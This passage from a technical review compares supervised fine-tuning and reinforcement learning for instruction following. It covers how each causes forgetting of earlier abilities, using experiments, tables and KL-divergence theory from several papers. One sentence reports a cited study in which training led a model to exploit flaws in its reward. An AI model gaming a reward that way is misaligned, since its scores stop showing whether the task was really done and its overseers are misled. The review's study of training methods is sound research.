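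The models probably did not forget facts, because scores on the original MMLU hardly moved. RLHF had also raised MMLU-Pro scores by 1.7, 3.4 and 1.7 points, and the instruction stage then lowered them by 1.4, 3.3 and 1.3. Part of this match could be chance, since an overestimate of the score after RLHF would exaggerate both the rise and the fall. But it could also mean that RLHF had improved how the models reasoned or presented their answers, and that the instruction stage undid the improvement. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that the instruction stage generally shortened the models' reasoning and made their word choice less varied, which fits this explanation.

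The drop in ArenaHard scores was more lasting. In early experiments, answers got worse when the reward depended only on meeting the constraints. For the models that always reason, the researchers therefore rewarded only answers that met their constraints, with a bonus for quality. ArenaHard scores still fell by about three points and did not recover.

Later Nvidia projects deal with regressions in different ways. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, moved instruction training to the start and trained some compatible tasks together. They then used the best intermediate model in each field as a teacher, and trained the final model to match the teachers' predictions on the final model's own answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) instead describes a main stage that trains on all its tasks in one mixture, partly to prevent regressions on individual tasks. Neither project is a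 controlled test of whether maths problems protect a model during instruction training.

### The missing ablation

Ren and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes. They removed the gradual build-up of constraints and the program-based rewards, and they also compared different checkers, but they did not remove the maths and science problems in either paper. Nobody appears to have published that test for their method.

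Testing whether the added problems protect mathematical ability would require training the same models on the 13,570 instructions alone. The August runs made 260 updates with 96 examples each, about 65 of them instructions. One new run should stop after about 176 updates, when the model has seen as many instructions as in August, and another should continue to 260. If mathematics scores fell in both runs, the added problems were probably protecting them. If scores fell only in the longer run, the extra instruction training would be the more likely cause. If they stayed level in both, the problems were not needed to maintain them. A run on the 6,430 problems alone would show how much the problems raise scores by themselves. Each version would need several random seeds, because the changes are only one to three points.

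The instruction-only model in *To Mix or To Merge* is the closest substitute, and its results suggest that mathematical ability would be preserved. But it started from a model that had just finished supervised fine-tuning and still had a lot of room to improve, so the results might not apply to a finished instruct model.

In contrast, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that training the base model Qwen3-8B on general tasks alone failed to bring out reasoning and led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. However, those tasks were not specifically constraint instructions, and a base model has to develop a habit of reasoning that an instruct model already has.

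## Supervised and reinforcement training compared on the same instruction-following task

The hindsight replay and VerIF teams both believe that their methods protect abilities outside the training data, but neither published general scores for a model trained by SFT on the same instructions. Chen and colleagues made that comparison in *Retaining by Doing* (ICML 2026). On their instruction task, SFT lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on other tests by 27.8 points, while GRPO lowered it by 3.4. They attribute the difference to on-policy data, and their evidence for this is good overall but weakest on the instruction task.

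### Four models and three methods

Chen and colleagues trained the instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 13,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 data for training and another 1,972 for testing, all with constraints that a program can check. They call this task IFEval, but it is different from the 541-prompt benchmark described earlier. Because the training and test prompts come from the same collection, a higher test score is only weak evidence that a model can follow unfamiliar constraints.

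Each model made two passes through the data with one of three methods:

- SFT on answers from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.
- Self-SFT on answers that the model itself wrote before training began, five per prompt.
- GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an answer that passed the checker and 0 for one that failed.

Both SFT datasets contained only answers that had passed the same checker, so wrong examples cannot explain any damage they did.

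Chen and colleagues calculated the drop by averaging the losses on five other tests: MMLU, MATH, two safety tests (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They also repeated the experiment with MMLU and then Countdown as the trained task. The table shows the results of instruction training. For the two smallest models, the paper gives exact figures only for the drop.

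| Model | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 26.2 | – | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 6.2 | – | 0.6 |

SFT caused more forgetting than GRPO in all four models. The two larger models also learned more under SFT than under GRPO, which may explain part of their extra forgetting. It cannot fully explain the difference for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 1.1 points on other tasks for each point it gained under SFT, but less than 0.2 under GRPO. Chen and colleagues also found that Self-SFT caused a much larger drop than GRPO for a similar gain, although the amount of forgetting under SFT depended on the learning rate.

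The model family mattered about as much as the method. SFT lowered the Llama models' scores by more than 26 points and the Qwen models' scores by about 6. Model size made little difference within either family. Someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that SFT on instructions does moderate harm.

The methods differed more on the other two tasks. SFT on MMLU questions lowered the average by 38.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and SFT on Countdown lowered it by 36.4 and 29.2 points, respectively. None of the corresponding GRPO runs lowered the average by more than 0.2 points.

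### Five tests in one average

The paper does not list the MATH or safety scores separately, so we can't tell which abilities suffered. Llama-3.1-8B's average drop of 3.4 points under GRPO is a net loss of 17 points across five tests. The model could have lost all 17 in mathematics, or 8.5 on each safety test and nothing in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's average drop of 0.2 points could also be the net result of larger losses and gains.

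The safety tests may well account for some of Llama's loss. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found more severe forgetting between contrasting domains, such as instruction following and safety. Rewarding a model for meeting constraints also doesn't train it to refuse harmful requests. If safety scores account for the 3.4 points, training the model to follow instructions made it less safe, which is an alignment tax in reverse. If mathematics scores account for them, the training reduced the model's reasoning ability, an effect mostly absent from the other experiments that tested for it.

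Sampling error makes the smaller drops even harder to interpret. If each of the five tests had about 1,000 questions and scores were near 50%, the average would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B's loss under GRPO would then be real, but the other three GRPO drops could be noise.

Results are reported separately for one additional test, AlpacaEval, the chat test also used for VerIF, and they show that an average can hide much larger drops. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 36.5% to 22.5% after SFT on instructions, while its average on the five main tests fell by only 5.6 points. After GRPO, the win rate was 35.2%. From 41.6%, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell to 23.5% with SFT and rose to 43.1% with GRPO.

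SFT on Countdown produced the most extreme result, reducing the two models' win rates to 0.0% and 0.4%. The models probably learned to treat every request somewhat like a number puzzle, rather than losing almost all their ability to answer questions. If so, they forgot in the sense that the usual prompt no longer brings out that ability.

### Testing the on-policy explanation

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways that might protect old abilities. It trains on fresh answers from the current model, penalises divergence from the starting model, and weights each answer by its advantage. Chen and colleagues changed each of these separately to try to find out which matters.

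Setting the KL penalty coefficient to zero instead of 0.05 left gains and drops about the same in most cases, so the penalty was generally not what protected the models. The exception was the Llama family on the instruction task.

To test the effect of the advantage, they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which in their version uses the raw reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE ignores failed answers and raises the probability of successful ones, as SFT would. It therefore closely resembles Self-SFT, except that the model keeps writing new answers as it learns.

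| Trained task | Model | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

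On MMLU and Countdown, REINFORCE learned more slowly than GRPO but caused no forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much a model learns, while on-policy data protect what it already knows.

They also tried to reduce forgetting in SFT by making its data more on-policy. In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass and trains on the correct ones. This matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. These experiments are the best evidence for the explanation because they change the data but keep the SFT objective. Iterative-SFT is also useful in practice, since writing answers once per pass takes less compute than writing them at every step.

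Training a model on its own correct answers can evidently still cause large drops in performance if the model has changed since it wrote them, as happened with Self-SFT. On the instruction task, Self-SFT caused much smaller drops than ordinary SFT, 6.9 points against 26.2 in Llama-3.2-1B and 3.0 against 6.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MMLU, its drops were slightly larger, 34.6 points against 28.9 in Llama and 14.0 against 11.9 in Qwen.

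### Where the explanation is weakest

On the instruction task, the two features that Chen and colleagues rule out elsewhere both seem to matter. The Llama models needed the KL penalty to get the usual trade-off. With REINFORCE, Llama-3.1-8B's drop grew from 3.4 to 7.7 points, for almost the same gain. If on-policy data were the whole explanation, the two drops should have been similar.

On-policy data still account for most of the difference between SFT and GRPO in that model. Switching from SFT to REINFORCE removes 20.1 of the 24.4 points, and adding the advantage removes the other 4.3. This slightly overstates the effect of on-policy data, because REINFORCE also gained 7.4 points less than SFT on the trained task.

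The Qwen result is less favourable. With REINFORCE, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.7 points and lost 2.9, or about half a point lost for every point gained. With SFT, the loss was less than a quarter of a point for every point gained. This doesn't show that REINFORCE is worse than SFT, because the loss may not grow in proportion to the gain and 2.9 points is not far above the likely noise. But for this model and task, on-policy data alone did not produce a clearly better trade-off.

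Iterative-SFT could have strengthened the case, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the Qwen models. On the instruction task, SFT caused the largest drop in Llama, more than four times the drop in the Qwen models. Running Iterative-SFT on Llama-3.1-8B and reporting mathematics and safety scores separately would be a much harder test.

### Why a mode-seeking objective might forget less

The usual theory of these objectives predicts the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. Let $\pi^*$ be the distribution of answers that training aims for. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from this target, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse:

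$$\text{SFT: } \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big], \qquad \text{RL: } \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big].$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes forward from reverse KL by which distribution supplies the samples. Forward KL uses samples from the target and heavily penalises the model for giving almost no probability to something the target contains. This makes it "mode-covering", where a mode is a peak in the distribution. Reverse KL uses samples from the model and penalises it only for what it writes, so the model can ignore part of the target without penalty. This makes it "mode-seeking". Because reverse KL lets the model ignore a peak, it ought to be more likely to make the model abandon old behaviour.

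Chen and colleagues examine this puzzle with bell curves on a line. In the target distribution, an old peak at −3 represents existing knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, while a new peak at 3.5 represents the new task and holds 25%. They measure retention by how much the model's curve overlaps the old peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, and learning by how much it overlaps the new one.

Suppose first that the model has only one peak, which starts at −3.2. It cannot cover both parts of the target well, so it has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The model forgets slightly less under forward KL, as the usual theory predicts, because forward KL stretches the curve across the gap.

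When the model has two peaks, with 75% of its probability around −3.5 and 25% around 0.5, reverse KL moves the nearer peak from 0.5 towards 3.5 and leaves the other almost untouched. The model's samples around −3.5 already match the target fairly well, so they change the model little. Forward KL uses samples only from the new task. It first stretches the nearer peak towards them and then takes probability from the old peak to cover them. With forward KL, reaching the same gain of 0.9 reduced the old overlap by 0.12 at a high learning rate, and at a low rate the model failed to learn the new task.

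Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the curve with two peaks, because it already has many distinct behaviours. A model that sometimes keeps to a word limit can do so more often without changing how it solves equations. VerIF's starting models could already follow some instructions inconsistently, since with repeated attempts they solved many IFEval prompts that they failed in a single attempt.

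The protection weakens when the new task is far from anything the model already does. In the simulation above, the model's second peak started 3 units from its destination. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, reverse KL began to cause forgetting as well. Reinforcement learning may therefore be safe for constraints that a model already meets occasionally, but less safe for those it almost never meets.

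### A theorem, and what its target contains

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, formalised the simulation in theorems. They distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In mass forgetting, the model stops using an old behaviour, although it may still represent that behaviour perfectly. In old-component drift, the model still uses the old behaviour, but the behaviour has changed.

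Their simplest case assumes that old and new answers never overlap. Let $\beta$ now stand for the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour (in this theory it is not the penalty coefficient), and let $\alpha$ be the share it ought to keep. If the model already represents both behaviours correctly, SFT on new data alone minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_\beta) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

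This is 1.39 when $\beta = 0.75$, 0.69 when $\beta = 0.5$, and 0 when $\beta = 0$. Every reduction in old behaviour improves the objective, so with enough training the model abandons it completely. The reverse KL from a target that keeps a share $\alpha$ of old behaviour is instead

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p_\alpha) = \beta\,\big(\log\beta - \log\alpha\big) + (1-\beta)\,\big(\log(1-\beta) - \log(1-\alpha)\big),$$

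which reaches its minimum of zero at $\beta = \alpha$. The model keeps exactly the right share.

The theorems extend this to overlapping bell curves. Under reverse KL, an old behaviour that is already correct can drift only because it overlaps with the new one. The bound on this drift shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the two behaviours. This is consistent with the simulation in which distance caused forgetting, because that distance was between the model's starting point and the new task. Old abilities are safest when the new task is far from them but close to something else the model can do.

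However, the RL target $p_\alpha$ includes old behaviour and the SFT target $p_{\text{new}}$ does not. Swapping the targets reverses the result, so that forward KL from $p_\alpha$ is smallest at $\beta = \alpha$ and reverse KL from $p_{\text{new}}$ requires $\beta = 0$. In this simple case, whether the model forgets depends on whether the target includes old behaviour, not on the direction of the divergence. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's own result on replay is consistent with this. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data shows old behaviour, the model keeps a share $\lambda$ of it.

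They justify the RL target by the KL penalty, which does bring the starting model into the objective. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the distribution that reinforcement learning aims for:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At their setting of 0.05, a correct answer gets a boost of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, relative to a failed one. Correct answers keep the same proportions to one another as in the starting model, and failed answers almost disappear.

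Old behaviour therefore survives in the target only if it is rewarded. Suppose 75% of a model's answers to a prompt are old answers that fail and 25% are new ones that pass. The target then gives the old answers about six billionths of the probability. The theory assumes they keep the full 75%, which would require them to score as well as the new ones. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan similarly prove that TTT-Discover, a recent method that strongly favours high rewards, can abandon the old behaviour for one with a higher reward if the KL penalty is too weak.

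The theory also doesn't fit most of Chen and colleagues' runs. If the KL penalty keeps old behaviour in the target, removing the penalty should cause forgetting, but it did so only for Llama trained on instructions.

The bell curves omit the prompt, which is part of the difficulty. A model asked for an advertisement almost never replies with algebra, so on-policy training rarely weakens its algebra directly. SFT on advertisements does not either, because the data contains no algebra. Both methods can still change mathematical ability through the weights that the two tasks share, but a theory about different answers to one prompt does not describe this effect.

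### Reward variance as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, independently found the same pattern and attributed it to the advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. The MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with SFT and rose to 48.3 with GRPO. SFT on all seven tasks at once also lowered the score, to 33.2, so training on the tasks in sequence did not cause the drop.

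Their theory measures how strongly an update $g$ disturbs the weights that matter for old tasks. They call this the forgetting risk, $\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F g$, where $F$ is a matrix that records how sensitive the model's old answers are to each weight. In reinforcement learning, the advantage multiplies the update, so the risk depends on the square of the advantage. If the advantage is the reward minus its average, its mean square is the variance of the reward, and under some further assumptions

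$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] \approx \mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot \mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}).$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers succeed and falls to 0.09 when 90% do. Updates should therefore become smaller as the model masters a task, whereas SFT keeps moving the model toward its target answers.

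The theorem doesn't fit GRPO, the method Lai and colleagues use most. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance. The four bicycle advertisements had advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Their squares average 1, as they do for any group with unequal rewards. The optimiser is another reason for doubt, because AdamW, which Chen and colleagues used, largely adjusts for the overall size of the gradients. Making them all four times smaller would not make its steps four times smaller.

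Chen and colleagues present REINFORCE as evidence against this theory because it uses no advantage estimate yet caused no forgetting on MMLU and Countdown. On the instruction task, however, REINFORCE caused more forgetting than GRPO, as Lai and colleagues would expect. The advantage may therefore offer some protection on this task, even if the theorem is wrong about how.

Lai and colleagues' other results also suggest that on-policy data are not always enough. They tried ReMax, another on-policy algorithm, which compares each answer with the one the model considers most likely. After they trained it with ReMax, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 to 35.4 when it wrote out its reasoning, but rose from 40.0 to 41.0 when it answered directly. Because the score fell only with written reasoning, the training more likely harmed that reasoning than the model's knowledge.

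They agree with Chen and colleagues that the KL penalty is not the main protection against forgetting. GRPO's average accuracy on the seven tasks was 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it. But removing it made training unstable, and on the last three tasks they had to restart from earlier copies of the model. Some general abilities also suffered. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 86.6% to 74.2% without the penalty and rose to 88.5% with it. As in the Llama result, the penalty mattered for abilities outside the training data.

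### Training on mathematics and testing on instructions

The same contrast appears when models are trained on mathematics and tested on instruction following, among other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B only on mathematics problems. For SFT they used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, with or without its long reasoning. For GRPO they used the same problems and rewarded correct final answers. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, and HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up claims.

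| Test | Before | GRPO | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

SFT lowered the IFEval score by about 27 points, while GRPO left it level. This difference in forgetting cannot come from one model having learned much less, because GRPO and SFT with long reasoning improved mathematics by nearly the same amount. Both SFT models' IFEval scores fell by about the same amount, so long reasoning in the answers probably did not cause errors in the constraint checker.

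Some of the other losses probably reflect unreadable answers. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no judgements, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that it had stopped answering in the expected form. The experiment also started from a base model, which had more room to improve from any training than the instruct models that Chen and colleagues used.

In 2025, Huan and colleagues framed the result as a contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* instead names on-policy training as the key mechanism, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion using Iterative-SFT. A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also supports it. Harsh SFT retained 83% of the model's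 earlier performance, while on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on its own answers, retained 95%.

### What is wrong with someone else's correct answers?

If the teacher's answers are correct, something else about them must cause the damage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes that the damage depends on how well the teacher and student match. Reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates. After SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers, Google's Gemma-3-12B showed much broader forgetting than Qwen3-14B, which even outscored the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA Diamond.

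Chen and colleagues' results do not follow this pattern. Their teacher was a Llama model, yet the Llama students lost more than four times as much as the Qwen students on the instruction task, so a shared model family is evidently not a reliable sign that teacher and student are well matched.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines the mismatch token by token. SFT data contain many tokens to which the model gives a low probability while being confident in some other token. The model's own answers contain almost none of these "confident conflicts", because they consist mostly of tokens to which the model gave a high probability or about which it was unsure. SFT pushes hard on the conflicting tokens, since the loss is 4.6 on a token the model gave a probability of 1% and only 0.1 on one it gave 90%. Ignoring these tokens during SFT nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested,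 without any reinforcement learning. Using on-policy data and filtering the teacher's answers may therefore be two ways to avoid harmful tokens.

Many such conflicts could be matters of style. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show in a simple classifier how style alone can cause forgetting. Asked for 2 + 2, a teacher might write "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". SFT trains the model to prefer whichever form the teacher prefers, while a reward for correctness treats all three alike. The model's choice between two possible answers depends on

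$$D(x) = \underbrace{\langle \Delta\alpha, x\rangle}_{\text{meaning}} + \underbrace{\xi_\beta(x)}_{\text{style}},$$

where $x$ represents the prompt and the sign of $D$ decides the answer. At a given prompt, SFT and reinforcement learning push the meaning term in the same direction. If the model starts with no preference between styles, reinforcement learning with exact gradients leaves the style term at zero. SFT changes it whenever the teacher has a preference, and a large enough style term can reverse the sign of $D$, so the model gets an old question wrong after seeing only correct examples.

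The guarantee for reinforcement learning holds because the reward does not depend on style. Constraints such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a cheerful tone break that condition because they govern how an answer is expressed. The model has to change its style to earn the reward, and some of the change may carry over to questions that called for the old style. This might be why Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.4 points when trained with GRPO on the instruction task but none when trained on MMLU or Countdown, where the reward depends mainly on a correct answer. An experiment could test this by training one copy of the model on constraints about form and another on constraints about content, stopping both at the same gain, and comparing their mathematics scores.

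## Distance from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

Training on a model's own answers may protect older abilities by keeping the model close to where it started. If so, distance from the starting model should predict forgetting, whichever training method is used. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that it does, and propose an "empirical forgetting law" that relates the loss of old abilities to the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task. The law fits their experiments well, but other groups' results are mixed, and hardly any of the evidence comes from models trained to follow instructions.

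### Learning and forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions, or tool use, which requires writing correct calls to software. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, using the same prompts. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1, which solved 96% of the problems with up to 16 attempts at each. The SFT answers for chemistry came from GPT-4o.

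Six tests measured retention: MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). IFEval tests instruction following, so here that was one of the abilities the model might forget, not the one being trained. MMLU includes some mathematics questions, but none of the six is a dedicated mathematics test.

With either method, a model can usually learn more if it is allowed to forget more, so comparing one run of each could mislead. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With GRPO, scores on the old tests stayed nearly level as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old tests. The same contrast appeared in a 7-billion-parameter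 robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. Using a larger language model did not solve the problem, since SFT on chemistry led to much the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### A toy task with many right answers

Finding out what drives forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, which would require a lot of compute with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small image task. A three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so "8" is a correct response to a picture of a 4. Each picture has several acceptable answers, as a request for an advertisement does.

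The network first learned this task together with a second one, recognising items of clothing, from 500 pictures for each task. It then trained on digits alone, and the fall in its clothing accuracy measured forgetting. GRPO rewarded any answer that was a digit of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Each method produced about 500 networks across 15 learning rates, including copies saved during training.

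The distance in the law is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. It grows when the trained model gives little probability to answers that the starting model often gave. The reference point is the starting model, unlike in the theorems of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, which measure the distance to the target of training.

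When the researchers plotted forgetting against this distance, the networks trained by SFT and by GRPO fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting among these networks ($R^2 = 0.96$) and 71% among the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. But this is true of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, so it does not rule out a second cause of forgetting that the distance does not capture.

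A close fit also doesn't show that distance causes forgetting. A higher learning rate moves a network further from the starting model by almost any measure and also makes it forget more, so many measures would correlate with forgetting across these runs. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless describe forgetting as "determined by" the KL divergence. Their evidence for this stronger claim is mainly an experiment in which they deliberately changed the distance.

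### SFT on the closest correct answers

Suppose the starting network assigns a picture of a 4 probability 0.4 of being "4", 0.1 of being "8" and 0.5 of being an odd digit. Shenfeld and colleagues' oracle removes the odd digits and rescales the rest, so it labels the picture "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20% of the time. Of all the correct ways to label the picture, this one is closest to the network's original probabilities.

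SFT on the oracle's labels forgot less than GRPO at the same accuracy, and gave the best trade-off between accuracy and forgetting of any method in the experiment. SFT should not have beaten GRPO if reinforcement learning protected old abilities through some special feature of its updates. In a second check, SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Chen and colleagues found much the same in language models when they ran SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run.

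An exact oracle is possible here because there are only ten labels. For an instruction such as "write an advertisement for a bicycle", nobody can list every acceptable response, let alone calculate the starting model's probability for each.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

The theorem in *RL's Razor* concerns a model that chooses from a finite set of answers and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Let $P^*$ be the set of policies that always succeed and $\Pi$ the set of policies the model can represent. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, converges to

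$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big],$$

the successful policy closest to the starting point.

The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first discards the failed answers and rescales the successful ones, and the second fits the model to the result. The first step picks the closest successful distribution because, for any distribution $q$ that contains only successes,

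$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, \pi_0\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{success})\big] - \log p,$$

where $p$ is the starting model's success rate. The last term is the same for every $q$. The other term is zero only if $q$ keeps the successful answers in their original proportions.

In the example, $p$ is 0.5. Keeping only the successes gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL of $\log 2 = 0.69$. A teacher who always writes "8" is also always right, but imitating that teacher gives a KL of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$. The extra 1.61 comes from adopting the teacher's choice among correct answers and does not improve accuracy. Imitating a teacher who always writes "4" would give a KL of only 0.92, so SFT need not move a model far if the teacher's answers are ones the model is already likely to give.

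Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network does not meet all the theorem's conditions and may not reach the closest solution. One condition is that the model nearly completes the second step before the next round of sampling, but in practice it takes only a small step before sampling again. This matters even in the example, because the policy gradient pushes up each successful answer in proportion to its current probability, so "4" gains faster than "8". If we treat the odd digits as one answer and follow the exact gradient until failures fall to 1%, the model gives "4" a probability of about 0.96 and "8" about 0.03. The KL is then about 0.76, compared with a minimum of 0.64 at that success rate and about 2.2 for imitating "8". Reinforcement learning therefore stays close to the starting model but does not find the closest solution, which might be why the oracle beat it.

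Experiments on the chemistry task support the link between on-policy data and a smaller distance from the starting model. REINFORCE moved the model about as little as GRPO did. SimPO, which learns from correct and incorrect answers written by other models, moved it about as far as SFT did.

### Two different distances

The theorem is about $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$, which averages over the trained model's answers, while the forgetting law uses $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi]$, which averages over the starting model's answers. The table compares the two divergences for three ways the trained network could respond to the picture of a 4.

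| Outcome | "4" | "8" | Odd digits | KL in the theorem | KL in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions, 1% failures | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Original proportions, 0.01% failures | 0.7999 | 0.2000 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| Mostly "8", 1% failures | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 3.20 |

The second network is much closer to the starting network than the third is by the theorem's measure, but further away by the law's. The starting network often answered with an odd digit. Training is meant to eliminate those answers, but the law's KL grows without limit as they disappear. The theorem therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning minimises the quantity that predicts forgetting.

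In the toy task the two measures usually rose and fell together, and the one used in the theorem predicted forgetting almost as well as the other, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. This is reassuring for developers who use a KL penalty, because the usual penalty also averages over the trained model's answers.

Both measures use prompts from the new task, which is convenient because nobody can collect prompts for everything a language model knows. It also means that the law has no guarantee behind it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of a different kind. If an old task has scores between 0 and $B$, training can change the average score by at most

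$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the divergence over whole answers to prompts from the old task. A divergence of 0.02 on mathematics problems limits the loss of accuracy to 10 points, while a divergence of 2 allows any loss at all. No such limit follows from a small divergence on requests for advertisements. Shenfeld and colleagues say themselves that they lack a mechanism to explain why movement on the new task should disturb old knowledge.

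### Weights, activations and sparsity

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested other measures of change on the toy task. The table gives the $R^2$ of a quadratic fit between each measure and forgetting. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The Fisher weighting counts a change in a weight more heavily if the old task is sensitive to that weight. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch an input.

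| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL, averaged over the trained model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
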